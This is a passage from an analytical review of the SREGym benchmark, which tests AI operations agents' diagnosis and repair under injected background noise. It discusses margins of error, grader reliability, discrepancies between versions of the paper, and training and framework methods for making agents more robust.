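Stratus kept 139 of its 166 correct diagnoses (84 percent) under noise, and Claude Code kept 169 of 196 (86 percent). Stratus met an average of 1.9 disturbances per run, so it lost about 9 percent of its correct diagnoses per disturbance. Claude Code met 2.9 and lost about 5 percent per disturbance. On this reading, Claude Code resists noise considerably better than Stratus, but the totals are close because its slower runs expose it to more disturbances.

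The conclusion depends on how the harm grows with the number of disturbances, which has not been measured. If the first disturbance does nearly all the harm, later ones add little and the two agents are about equally sensitive. Doubling the number of disturbances would help test this. Under the simple model, in which each disturbance lowers the diagnosis rate by the same proportion, Stratus's rate would fall from 61.5 percent without noise to about 43 percent with doubled noise. If the first disturbance does nearly all the harm, the rate would stay close to the 51.5 percent that Clark and colleagues measured with the original amount of noise.

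Counting only the disturbances during an investigation can also understate how much noise an agent sees. Logs, metrics and pod start times record earlier events, so an agent that looks back over the past half hour may find noise from before it was launched. The count can overstate exposure too, since an agent may never look at a component that the noise affects. Two agents with equal numbers in the table could therefore see quite different amounts of noise.

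Noise can also expose an agent to more disturbances by slowing it down. If Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 had taken 114 seconds, as it did without noise, it would have met about 1.6 disturbances, compared with 1.9 at its slower pace under noise. The difference is small here but could build up during a long repair.

There is still a good argument for a clock-based schedule. A real system does not pause while an agent thinks, so a slow agent in production will also encounter more unrelated events. That extra exposure is fair in a test of which agent restores service more often in a busy system. To find out which agent is better at ignoring distractions, however, researchers need to equalise exposure or at least report it.

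Existing runs could help show whether the diagnosis rate falls steadily as exposure to noise rises, if logs record when each disturbance began. Grouping the noisy runs by their total number of disturbances would be misleading, because runs on difficult problems last longer and so are exposed to more disturbances. Counting only disturbances in the first minute or two would largely avoid this problem, provided that the starting point of the noise cycle varied at random from run to run.

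## How sure can we be that a measured drop is real?

Clark and colleagues report their success rates without error bars. In the paper's conference checklist, they answer "yes" to the question about statistical significance, citing their three runs per problem. Readers have to estimate the margin of error themselves from those runs.

### The margin on a drop

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its clean runs and a share q of its noisy runs, with n runs in each condition. If every run is independent of the others, the standard error of the fall, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

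SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ].

Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis fell from 0.726 to 0.626, with 270 runs in each condition. This gives

SE = √[ (0.726 × 0.274 + 0.626 × 0.374) / 270 ] = 0.040,

or 4 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so the fall of 10 points has an interval from 2 to 18. Noise probably did hurt Claude Code's diagnoses, but the true loss could be small or nearly twice the published one.

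The same calculation for each pair gives these falls in percentage points, with intervals in brackets. A negative number means the score rose.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Mitigation | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 (2 to 18) | 17 (10 to 25) | 15 (7 to 24) |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 2 (−6 to 10) | −1 (−10 to 7) | 1 (−7 to 8) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 (2 to 18) | −1 (−8 to 6) | 7 (−1 to 15) |
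| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11 (3 to 19) | 2 (−6 to 10) | 7 (−1 to 16) |

Only Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 has an end-to-end fall whose interval excludes zero. The 7-point falls for Claude Code and Codex may well be real, but 270 runs per condition are too few to confirm either one on its own. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 7-point fall, researchers would need about 770 runs per condition, or nearly nine runs of each problem instead of three.

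The evidence is much stronger for the four pairs combined. Their end-to-end successes fell from 530 to 448 out of 1,080, a drop of 7.6 points with a confidence interval of about 3 to 12. We can therefore be fairly sure that SREGym's noise lowers success on average, but much less sure how large the drop is for a given agent.

The change in the ranking is even less certain. Under noise, Codex had 17 more end-to-end successes than Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, a lead of 6 points, but the interval runs from −2 to 15. Stratus's drop in repairs is more certain. It lost 18 points more in mitigation than Claude Code did, with an interval from 8 to 29.

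### Comparing problem by problem

The 270 runs are three runs on each of 90 problems, but the formula treats them as 270 independent results. Runs on the same problem share a fault, an application and a set of clues, so their results tend to agree. In the extreme case, an agent always passes some problems and always fails the rest, and the second and third runs add no information. Su and colleagues' system got the same result in all five runs on each fault, while the results of Jha and colleagues' GPT-4o agent varied far more.

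SREGym uses the same 90 problems in the clean and noisy conditions, so researchers can compare each problem with itself and remove differences in difficulty. If the conditions used different problems, the margin would be wider because one set might be harder. In the extreme case, the standard error of Claude Code's diagnosis result would be 4.0 × √3, or 6.9 points.

An invented example with six problems shows how much this can help. The numbers are successes out of three runs.

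| Problem | Clean | Noisy | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent succeeds in 11 of 18 clean runs and 8 of 18 noisy ones, a fall of 17 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 16 points, almost as large as the fall. Much of that standard error comes from the difference in difficulty between easy problems such as A and hopeless ones such as F, which is unrelated to the background noise.

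The paired method starts from the change on each problem. If cᵢ is the number of clean successes on problem i and nᵢ the number of noisy ones, then

dᵢ = (cᵢ − nᵢ)/3 and SE = s/√N,

where s is the standard deviation of the changes and N is the number of problems. Here the changes are 0 or 1/3, s is 0.183, and the standard error is 0.183/√6 = 0.075. The fall is still 17 points, but its standard error is now 7.5 points instead of 16.

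Clark and colleagues' charts make this comparison possible for end-to-end success. For every problem and every pair, a coloured cell shows whether the agent succeeded in none, one, two or all three of its runs. The interval for Claude Code's 7-point fall would exclude zero if the changes on the 90 problems had a standard deviation below about 34 points, or roughly one run in three. If every problem were equally hard and noise affected them all equally, the standard deviation would be about 40 points. The paired test therefore doesn't have to be much more precise than the simple one for the interval to exclude zero.

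Pairing does not always narrow the interval, however. If noise greatly hurts results on some problems and improves them on others, the changes vary widely and the interval widens. It should, because the average change could differ more with another selection of problems.

A single cell of these charts is weak evidence of a real change, because an agent with a 50 percent chance of success in both conditions will show a change of two or three successes on 22 percent of problems by luck.

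A coarser comparison is possible with the paper's results for three groups of problems. One group comes directly from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Another consists of new problems with similar failures, and the remaining 13 problems involve kinds of failure found only in SREGym, such as disk errors and retry storms. Claude Code's correct diagnoses were as follows:

| Group | Runs per condition | Clean | Noisy | Change in points |
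|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ported from older benchmarks | 102 | 76 | 68 | −8 |
| New problems, similar failures | 129 | 105 | 81 | −19 |
| New kinds of failure | 39 | 15 | 20 | +13 |

Comparing within each group and then combining the results only reduces the standard error from 4.0 to 3.9 points, because the problems within a group still differ greatly in difficulty. But the drop was very uneven across groups. The problems with similar failures account for 24 of the 27 diagnoses that Claude Code lost overall, and on the new kinds of failure it did better with noise than without.

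### Did noise help Claude Code on the new failures?

The rise is even larger end-to-end. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, Claude Code succeeded in 11 of 39 runs (28.2 percent) in the clean condition and 19 of 39 (48.7 percent) under noise. The other three pairs combined went from 17 successes to 16.

The published rates allow a count of every outcome:

| Outcome | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
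| Correct diagnosis, repaired | 11 | 19 |
| Correct diagnosis, not repaired | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong diagnosis, repaired | 18 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnosis, not repaired | 6 | 8 |

Claude Code repaired 29 systems without noise and 30 with it. Its end-to-end score rose with noise because it made five more correct diagnoses and because its repairs coincided with correct diagnoses more often. If the noise really helped, it must therefore have helped mostly with diagnosis.

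Chance could easily produce a result like this. If the runs are treated as independent, the rise of 20.5 points has an interval from about −1 to 42. If noise had no effect, a gap of eight or more successes in either direction would occur about 10 percent of the time. This rise is also the most striking of twelve comparisons (four pairs, each compared on three groups of problems), and at least one rise this unusual would turn up by chance in nearly half of such sets of twelve.

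The true uncertainty is probably larger, because runs on the same problem tend to have the same result. Three problems that each went from no successes to three could account for the whole rise. Conditions may also have differed between the clean and noisy runs. Clark and colleagues do not describe the order of the runs, and if the clean ones came first, any later change in the model provider's service or the test machines would look like an effect of noise. Alternating clean and noisy runs would prevent this.

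Noise could really help, for example by making an agent look around more before it commits to a change. Claude Code did make about 12 percent more reads before its first change with noise, averaged over all 90 problems. But it made fewer correct diagnoses on the other 77 problems, where extra reading should have helped too.

Noise could also expose a hidden weakness. Several of SREGym's metastable failures combine a bad application setting with a tight limit on memory or processor time, and the limit produces no errors of its own. Noise that restarts a pod or loads a machine might reveal the limit. However, Clark and colleagues report that no agent identified both parts of any metastable failure, which is evidence against this explanation for those problems.

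Chance seems the most likely explanation for the measured difference, and its effect may be concentrated in a few problems. About seven runs of each of the 13 problems in each condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise of 20 points.

Dropping the odd group because its result looks wrong would bias the estimate. It would also make the overall result statistically clear, since Claude Code's end-to-end success fell by 12 points on the other 77 problems, with an interval from 3 to 21. An analyst who would have kept the group if it had shown a large fall has no good reason to remove it.

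### Low scores leave little room to fall

The new kinds of failure are also the hardest, so scores on them start low and noise has less room to lower them, which is called a floor effect. On these problems, all four pairs together made 44 correct diagnoses in 156 clean runs and 46 in the noisy runs. On the other 77 problems, they made 91 fewer correct diagnoses in the noisy runs than in the clean ones.

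If an agent never solves a problem in runs without noise, its score on that problem can only stay at zero or rise when noise is added. An analyst who retested only those problems under noise would probably see an apparent improvement even if noise had no effect, because some of the zeros were bad luck.

Floor effects also complicate comparisons between agents. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 had only a small fall in diagnosis, but it started lower than Claude Code. Relative losses make some allowance for the lower start, and by that measure it lost 5.5 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 14 percent for Claude Code. This isn't enough to show that Stratus with Kimi K2.5 is more robust, because at Claude Code's rate it would have lost 15 diagnoses instead of six, and a difference of nine is well within the margin of error.

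Relative changes are unstable when the starting score is low. On the new kinds of failure, Stratus with Kimi K2.5 went from five successful repairs to nine, so four more successful runs produced a relative rise of 80 percent. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 lost 12 points in diagnosis on the ported problems and 13 points on the new kinds of failure, but the relative falls were 17 and 38 percent. Readers need the raw counts to see that the 38 percent fall was from 13 correct diagnoses to eight.

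The absolute drop is usually more useful for deciding whether to use an agent, because it gives the number of extra failures per hundred incidents. The relative drop is better for judging how sensitive an agent's existing ability is to noise.

### How the grader treats a partly wrong diagnosis

A drop that chance cannot explain may still partly reflect how the grader handles agents' answers under noise. SREGym's nine-question checklist requires seven yes answers to pass, so a diagnosis that names both the true cause and a noisy component can pass or fail depending on what it says about that component.

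Take the online shop whose front end lacks the cart service's address, and suppose that noise restarts the currency service during the investigation. Diagnosis A blames the missing address and adds that the restart may have contributed a few errors. Diagnosis B gives the same missing address, but also blames a memory shortage in the currency service as an equal cause. The grader would probably answer as follows:

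| Question about the diagnosis | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the component where the fault began? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it separate the origin from later effects? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it avoid naming a healthy component as the origin? | Yes | No |
| Does it identify the right mechanism? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give details, such as the variable's name? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it avoid an unrelated type of fault? | Yes | No |
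| Does it avoid blaming uninvolved components? | No | No |
| Does it include all the components involved? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it describe the right symptoms? | Yes | Yes |
| Yes answers | 8 | 6 |

Diagnosis A passes and diagnosis B fails, although both contain everything an engineer needs to repair the shop. B loses one question in each of the checklist's three dimensions for the same mistake, and three lost questions are just enough to fail.

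Marking B down is reasonable, because an engineer who trusted it would waste time on the currency service. But B fails differently from a diagnosis that misses the front end altogether, and the published pass rates combine the two kinds of failure. Some of the 89 diagnoses that the four pairs lost under noise may have failed the way B did. Reporting the scores for the three dimensions separately for clean and noisy runs would help show how many. Results at a threshold of six or eight yes answers would show whether the drop depends on the threshold chosen.

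#### Agreement with a human expert

Some of the grader's 95 percent agreement with a human expert would happen by luck, so Clark and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The reported kappa of 0.90 implies that pₑ was about 0.5, since (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.90.

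That agreement is high, but it is based on the judgment of one expert, who is also a co-author of the paper. With 100 diagnoses, the confidence interval for the 95 percent agreement runs from about 89 to 98 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a more demanding audit of a coding benchmark, in which five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and formed their own judgments before seeing the automated analysis.

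Human judgments are not perfectly consistent either. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR studied AI-written code changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. It found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of them, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Clark and colleagues had only one expert, so they could not measure how often experts disagree.

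The choice of grading model matters more than Clark and colleagues suggest. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 agreed with each other on 97 of the 100 diagnoses, which the researchers take as a sign that the checklist, rather than the model, determines the verdict. But GPT-5.4 agreed with the human on only 85 diagnoses and Kimi K2.5 on only 88, so the two models may share the same mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the grader the researchers chose, disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 12 diagnoses, so switching graders could move a success rate by as much as the noise did.

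#### Could grading errors create the drop?

Using the same grader in both conditions removes much of this problem. Suppose the grader wrongly passes a share a of bad diagnoses and wrongly fails a share b of good ones. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b).

The measured drop is therefore the true drop multiplied by (1 − a − b), so errors that are equally common in both conditions shrink a drop and do not create one. If a and b are both 5 percent, a true drop of 11 points is measured as about 10.

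Grading errors could create part of a drop if they are more common under noise. Mixed diagnoses such as A and B are presumably both harder to grade and more common in noisy runs. To produce Claude Code's whole 10-point fall, the grader would have to wrongly fail about 10 more diagnoses per hundred noisy runs than per hundred clean ones. This seems unlikely, since it disagreed with the expert on only five of 100 cases. But Clark and colleagues do not say how many of those cases came from noisy runs, and a check on noisy runs alone would be more reassuring.

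### Is the noise still running when the grader checks the repair?

A program grades the mitigation, so the checklist doesn't affect that grade. The program checks the state of the cluster and what users experience, including the share of requests that succeed. If a noise injector is dropping packets during the check, some requests may fail even though the agent has repaired the fault, and the program could reject the repair.

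Neither the evaluation paper nor the demonstration paper states whether SREGym stops the noise before grading. In the May 2026 copy of the evaluation paper, Clark and colleagues write that the noise runs "while the target fault is active". Taken literally, this means the noise ends once the agent removes the fault, but the phrase may only mean that the two occur together. The Python service that coordinates the test could easily pause the noise before grading.

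Claude Code's steady mitigation rate suggests that such rejections were rare, and the margin of error puts a rough limit on them. At its unfavourable end, the rate fell by 6 or 7 points, which would be about 9 percent of Claude Code's repairs. If the grader had rejected every good repair that it checked during a disturbance, the loss should have been at least 40 percent. (This assumes that noise did not also make the agent better at repairing systems.)

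Designers can avoid the question by stopping the noise, waiting for its effects to pass, and then grading. Repeated checks over several minutes would also work. SREGym already needs to watch metastable failures for a while to tell a lasting recovery from a brief one.

### Two versions of the results

The published numbers themselves have changed. The copy of the paper from May 2026 on an author's website and the current version, from November, describe the same experiment but give different success rates. These are the largest differences, in percent:

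| Result, clean → noisy | May copy | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5, mitigation | 60.6 → 57.3 | 40.4 → 41.9 |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5, end-to-end | 32.9 → 30.4 | 27.4 → 26.7 |
| Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, mitigation | 78.5 → 65.5 | 78.5 → 61.1 |
| Codex, mitigation | 65.2 → 64.0 | 63.7 → 61.9 |

Kimi K2.5's mitigation rate in clean runs differs by 20 points between the versions, far more than the difference between clean and noisy runs within either version. The effect of noise also changes direction, from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 1.5. Claude Code's overall success rates are the same in both versions.

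The current figures are almost certainly the better ones, because the May copy contradicts itself. Its breakdown by group gives Stratus with Kimi K2.5 clean mitigation rates of 46.1, 44.2 and 12.8 percent. An overall rate can't be higher than the rate in every group, so 60.6 percent is impossible if both tables count the same runs. Weighting the groups by their number of problems gives

(34 × 46.1 + 43 × 44.2 + 13 × 12.8)/90 = 40.4,

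which is the current figure. The other corrected mitigation rates also match their groups.

Clark and colleagues give no reason for the change, but the May table may have left out runs that ended without a graded repair, for example because the agent ran out of time. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 repaired 109 systems in the clean condition, which is 40.4 percent of all 270 runs and 60.6 percent of 180. The same explanation fits Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 under noise (165 repairs in 252 runs instead of 270) and both Codex figures (172 in 264 and 167 in 261). For Kimi K2.5 under noise, the closest fit is off by 0.1 percentage points.

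The pattern of omitted runs also roughly fits timeouts. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 was the slowest pair, averaging 1,349 of the 1,800 seconds allowed in the clean condition, and it would have had the most runs omitted. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 would have had none omitted without noise and 18 with it, which fits the current paper's statement that this pair often timed out under noise. If all 18 were timeouts, they could explain at most 18 of its 47 lost repairs. This explanation is inferred from rounded percentages, and the runs may have been left out for other reasons.

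If the inference is right, the time limit and the treatment of unfinished runs can matter more than the noise. Counting timeouts as failures would lower Kimi K2.5's clean mitigation rate by 20 points. For Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, it would raise the measured effect of noise on mitigation from 13 points to 17. An agent that times out has failed to restore the service within the limit, so the current version's method is fairer, but a longer limit might have produced a different score.

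Clark and colleagues also changed their account of what noise does to Stratus. In May, they wrote that noise hardly affected its token use because its filter removed the extra signals. But their table already showed the large fall with Sonnet 4.6. In the current version, they acknowledge the fall and mention the timeouts instead. The introduction still gives the old range for mitigation, 57.3 to 78.5 percent, while the results section gives 40.4 to 78.5 percent.

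## What makes an agent less sensitive to noise?

Developers can train an agent's model in noisy environments or change the framework around the model. The best evidence for training comes from experiments that injected noise into customer service and delivery tasks, rather than operations tasks. The evidence for changing the framework does come from operations tasks, but most of it is based on recorded failures without injected noise.

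### Training in noisy environments

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with their NoisyAgent method, a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the behaviour in its successful attempts more likely.

A separate language model adds much the same kinds of noise as AgentNoiseBench, such as vague users and failed tool calls. It changes the simulated user's behaviour before a task starts and alters some tool replies at random during the attempt.

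At most half of the attempts at each task are noisy. Training scores each attempt against others in the same condition:

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose the model succeeds in three of four clean attempts and one of four noisy ones. Each clean success then scores 0.58 and the noisy success scores 1.73, so training reinforces the noisy success three times as strongly. If all eight attempts formed one group, every success would score the same.

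Training begins without noise. Whenever the gap between the success rates with and without noise falls below 5 percentage points, the method makes the noise more severe and applies it to more attempts.

Chen, Cai and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with three standard training methods that used only clean tasks. The fairest comparison is with GSPO, because NoisyAgent is GSPO with noise added. The noisy tests came from AgentNoiseBench. These are average success rates over six groups of tasks, in percent:

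| Model and training | Clean | Noisy | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 19.3 | 14.9 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSPO | 28.6 | 22.1 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 28.7 | 21.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSPO | 35.9 | 27.5 | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7 | 32.1 | 15% |

Clean training raised both the clean and noisy scores but hardly changed the share of the score lost to noise. Noisy training reduced that share from about a quarter to about a seventh. It also slightly raised the clean score in all six groups for both models, but the researchers do not report repeating the training, so chance could explain some of this small gain.

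Mixing clean and noisy attempts in training mattered much more than the gradual schedule. On delivery tasks under noise, the smaller model scored 21.5 percent with the full method, 20 percent without the gradual schedule, 16 percent after training without noise, and 13.3 percent when every training attempt was noisy.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, gives similar results for a model with 560 billion parameters. Training with added noise raised the model's score from 13.3 to 20.5 percent on a noisy version of VitaBench and from 62.2 to 67.1 percent on a noisy version of τ²-Bench. Its scores on the versions without added noise rose by about one point. The replication is not independent, because Meituan researchers also worked on NoisyAgent, and Chen and Cai helped build AgentNoiseBench.

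It is uncertain whether an operations agent would benefit as much. Chen, Cai and colleagues examined 23 retail tasks that NoisyAgent completed under noise and the original 8B model did not. In 78 percent of them, the original model had gathered all the information it needed but never took the final action. In one case, it began recommending desk lamps instead of processing a return. SREGym's agents more often failed earlier, by blaming the wrong component.

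### Does the training help with unfamiliar noise?

The NoisyAgent results don't show how well the trained model would handle new domains or new kinds of noise. The training tasks came from the same domains as the tests, and the noise belonged to the same broad families. NoisyAgent did not hold back any kind of noise from training.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on some kinds of noise makes an agent less sensitive to others. They trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, on tasks with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. They then tested it on errors that were absent from the training and occur while a tool is running, such as time-outs. The model recovered about 27 percent of the performance that the same model lost to these errors when trained on clean tasks.

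Zhou and colleagues had expected no improvement on these unfamiliar errors. They suggest that the training made the model retry more persistently. This skill is narrow because each test task needs one correct tool call and the error always hits the first attempt. Retrying would not help an agent that sees an unrelated pod restart, because the agent has to decide that the restart is irrelevant.

Training under less perfect conditions can also make an agent perform worse. In *MLToolBench* (2026), which covers agents that develop machine-learning models, researchers removed 20 percent of the diagnostic tools at the start of each training attempt, then tested the agents with every tool available. The larger model's success rate was 58 percent on familiar kinds of task, compared with 69.2 percent after training with all the tools. On unfamiliar kinds, it was 36 percent, compared with 48 percent.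 Missing tools are not background noise, but the result suggests that difficulty in training does not always make an agent more robust.

None of these studies trained an agent to repair computer systems under noise. Clark and colleagues name a training ground as a next step for SREGym, whose software can already combine faults and components in 3,623 ways. Running time is an obstacle. NoisyAgent's appendix lists 100 training steps with 16 tasks each and 32 attempts per task, or 51,200 attempts in all. (The numbers in the main text imply four times as many.) At 771 seconds per attempt, Stratus's average with Sonnet 4.6 in a quiet system, 51,200 attempts would take almost 11,000 hours of running test systems. Such a project could train an agent with pod restarts alone and test it with network delays to see whether the skill carries over.

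### Should the model see all the telemetry?

Changing the framework takes fewer resources than training, and in DuMateBench the same model lost from 2 to 20 points depending on its framework. Researchers disagree about how much telemetry an operations agent's framework should pass to the model.

In *EviRCA*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary code should find the evidence and the language model should only interpret it. Their program calculates each metric's normal range from a full day of data. It then picks out large deviations that last for several consecutive samples, which removes isolated spikes. It also searches traces for failed or slow calls, and logs for unusual bursts of messages.

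The program summarises each anomaly on an "evidence card", which lists the component, the resource affected, the start time and the possible reasons. If several pods on one machine slow down together, it adds a card for the machine. The model reads the cards and can get more detail through a fixed set of read-only tools, but it can't run code or search the telemetry freely.

In one recorded failure, two databases had brief spikes in connections between 04:01 and 04:03 that closely resembled background noise. The system as a whole did not deteriorate until 04:19. The model rejected the spikes as transient and too early, and correctly blamed a pod whose processor use rose at 04:19 and stayed high.

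On the 335 cases of OpenRCA, EviRCA was fully correct 43.9 percent of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 40.6 percent with Qwen3.7-Plus. The best result from the two older methods, using the same models, was 15.2 percent. EviRCA also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens than one of them, RCA-Agent, which writes and runs its own analysis code. Datadog reports on its blog, *The Monitor*, that early operations agents gradually performed worse as more telemetry was fed into the model's summarising prompt.

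A filter can also remove evidence the model needs. In 22.5 percent of EviRCA's failures on single-fault cases, the faulty component never appeared on a card. In one of the three systems, this happened in 89.6 percent of the failed cases with network faults. The rule against isolated spikes would probably also discard evidence of intermittent faults, such as SREGym's occasional disk errors.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*. They ran three simple frameworks and five published diagnostic agents on 90 recorded failures from eight public datasets. Of the simple frameworks, Codex could write its own analysis code, another could query the telemetry with SQL, and the third selected evidence by fixed rules and gave it to the model in a single call. The published agents followed procedures that their designers had partly fixed in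 advance.

Averaged over three mid-priced models, the simple frameworks named the right component first in 65 to 77 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 53 percent for the published agents. (Codex ran on only two of the three models.)

In one case, an inventory service stopped receiving requests because of a configuration error. It logged no errors, but the cart service's logs contained hundreds of refused connections to it. The SQL agent and Codex found those lines. A published agent called FoA followed a procedure with no step for reading logs, and blamed the cart service. FoA was at some disadvantage because it normally chooses its procedure based on the type of fault, which Bi and colleagues withheld to avoid giving away the answer.

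Their results also allow a closer look at filtering, because the single-call framework showed the model only what the rules selected. These are the percentages of cases in which the first answer was right:

| Model | Selected evidence, one call | Codex, free access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4 | 87.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2 | 86.7 |

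Free access was 5 to 13 points better than the filtered version. Some of that advantage must come from being able to ask follow-up questions, so the table does not isolate the filter's effect. But even the filtered version beat the published agents on average, which suggests that rigid procedures did more harm than filtering the evidence.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both include RCA-Agent, which Wang, Qin and colleagues treat as an example of free exploration of raw telemetry. Bi and colleagues point out that the part of RCA-Agent in charge of the investigation sees only summaries of the data. EviRCA's large lead over RCA-Agent is therefore weak evidence that it would beat an agent such as Codex. There is no direct comparison of the two, because Bi and colleagues left EviRCA out of their tests on the grounds that it needs a hand-written adapter for each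 new system.

Neither study injected noise. Bi and colleagues removed 69 of the 542 cases they screened because the period before the fault was not clean or another fault was close by, which was their most common reason for excluding a case. Their results may therefore make free access look better than it would in a noisier environment, since an agent that reads everything had fewer irrelevant events to find.

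SREGym injected noise, and Stratus, which filters telemetry, had the largest end-to-end loss when it ran on Sonnet 4.6. The filter probably didn't cause that loss, since Stratus lost no more correct diagnoses than Claude Code, which has no filter. But the filter didn't visibly help either. A proper test would run the same agent with its filter on and off, in both clean and noisy conditions.

Until someone does that, the most sensible design is probably to give the model a filtered summary first and let it search the raw telemetry at any time. The summary would leave out most distractions, and the model would still have access to any clue the filter removed. Bi and colleagues similarly suggest giving the model diagnostic procedures as optional guidance.

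### Undoing failed repairs

Stratus can undo failed repairs, which keeps its mistakes from accumulating. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, compares this to a rollback mechanism and notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

Undoing repairs helps only if the agent can tell whether a repair worked, and noise makes that harder. Suppose the agent restores the cart service's address, and an injected network delay begins just before the agent checks the shop. Some requests still fail because of the delay, so the agent undoes a correct repair and looks for another cause.

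Clark and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Disturbances were active at least 40 percent of the time, so many checks must have coincided with one, although most disturbances would not have affected the component under repair. An agent could reduce the risk by waiting a few minutes and repeating a failed check before reversing anything.

### Looking again after a wait

The same precaution could help with diagnosis. By SREGym's definition, noise clears up by itself, while a fault normally stays until somebody repairs it. An agent that finds a suspicious signal can therefore wait and check it again. If the network is slow at first but normal three minutes later, the slowness is a poor explanation for carts that are still failing.

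On SREGym's schedule, if the two disturbances in each pair run together, an agent that notices one and checks again two to three minutes later will always do so in a quiet period. In production, though, nobody knows in advance how long a disturbance will last. The agent can wait without losing time by investigating other components, which would also interrupt the habit of stopping at the first anomaly.

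This argument rests on the definition, and none of the studies discussed here tested it. SREGym's agents do not appear to have adopted the approach unprompted. Deliberate waits made up 4.2 percent of Claude Code's tool calls in the quiet system and 2.8 percent in the noisy one. Codex's share stayed at 2.7 percent, and Stratus's fell slightly with both models.

Checking again later would not have prevented some of the mistakes that Clark and colleagues describe. The applications' low memory limits, for example, would have looked just as suspicious however long the agent waited. The effects of a fault last as long as the fault does, so a second check can't distinguish a broken service from the services that depend on it. The agent also has to check the current state of the system, because the record of a pod's restart remains after the pod has recovered.

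Intermittent faults are the most serious exception. Suppose a bad disk produces visible errors in only 30 percent of the agent's checks. After the agent sees one error, the next check will miss the fault 70 percent of the time, and the next three checks will all miss it 34 percent of the time (0.7³). The agent should therefore treat a signal that disappears as a less likely cause but not rule it out, especially if the failure itself also comes and goes.

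## What does a score under noise say about production?

A vendor might report that its agent lost only one percentage point when testers added noise. That suggests the disturbances in the test rarely changed the outcome on the test's problems, but it doesn't show that the agent is good at the work. On SREGym, Stratus with Kimi K2.5 lost less than one point end-to-end, yet it succeeded in only about a quarter of its noisy runs. Claude Code lost seven points and still succeeded in more than half.

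Noise probably hurts agents in real incidents too. Barton describes an early change to Datadog's agent that added the name of the affected service to the information it started with. The change helped in the few cases the engineers had tried, but it also pulled in many irrelevant signals, which made other investigations worse. The team noticed only when the agent began missing causes widely inside the company. Nobody had injected those signals, so irrelevant material can evidently mislead an agent outside a test environment. Barton gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

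Clark and colleagues call a high SREGym score "necessary but not sufficient" evidence that an agent is safe to give access to production. A high score may not be necessary for some uses, since an agent that only suggests causes to an engineer doesn't need a high mitigation score.

### Short noise in a small system

SREGym's pod crashes and resource stress imitate the routine turnover of pods in a busy system. Clark and colleagues name three kinds of disturbance that this noise leaves out.

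In a partial network partition, some machines lose contact with each other while a third can still reach both. Two checks from different places then give contradictory results, although both are accurate. Traffic anomalies are sharp swings in user demand, which can shift the metrics of the whole application at once. The third kind is slow exhaustion, in which a program uses up memory or disk space over hours or days. An agent could do well on SREGym by discounting anything that passes within two minutes, but that habit would not help it with slow exhaustion. (If the exhaustion needs a repair, it wouldn't count as noise under SREGym's definition anyway.)

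SREGym's systems are also small. The largest application, Train Ticket, has 40 microservices, while companies such as Uber, Netflix and Meta commonly run thousands. Clark and colleagues warn that results may not scale in proportion to system size.

The size of a system affects noise in two opposite ways. SREGym starts two disturbances every five minutes, a rate of 576 a day. That would be a lot for 40 services, at about 14 per service per day. For 4,000 services, it would be only about one per service per week, so a large company could easily have more unrelated trouble at any moment than SREGym does. But a random disturbance in a small system is more likely to land near the fault. SREGym's cluster has only three worker machines, so a heavy load on one of them could slow about a third of the pods. Because of these opposing effects, nobody can adjust a SREGym score for size by simply raising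 or lowering it.

### Live systems or recorded ones

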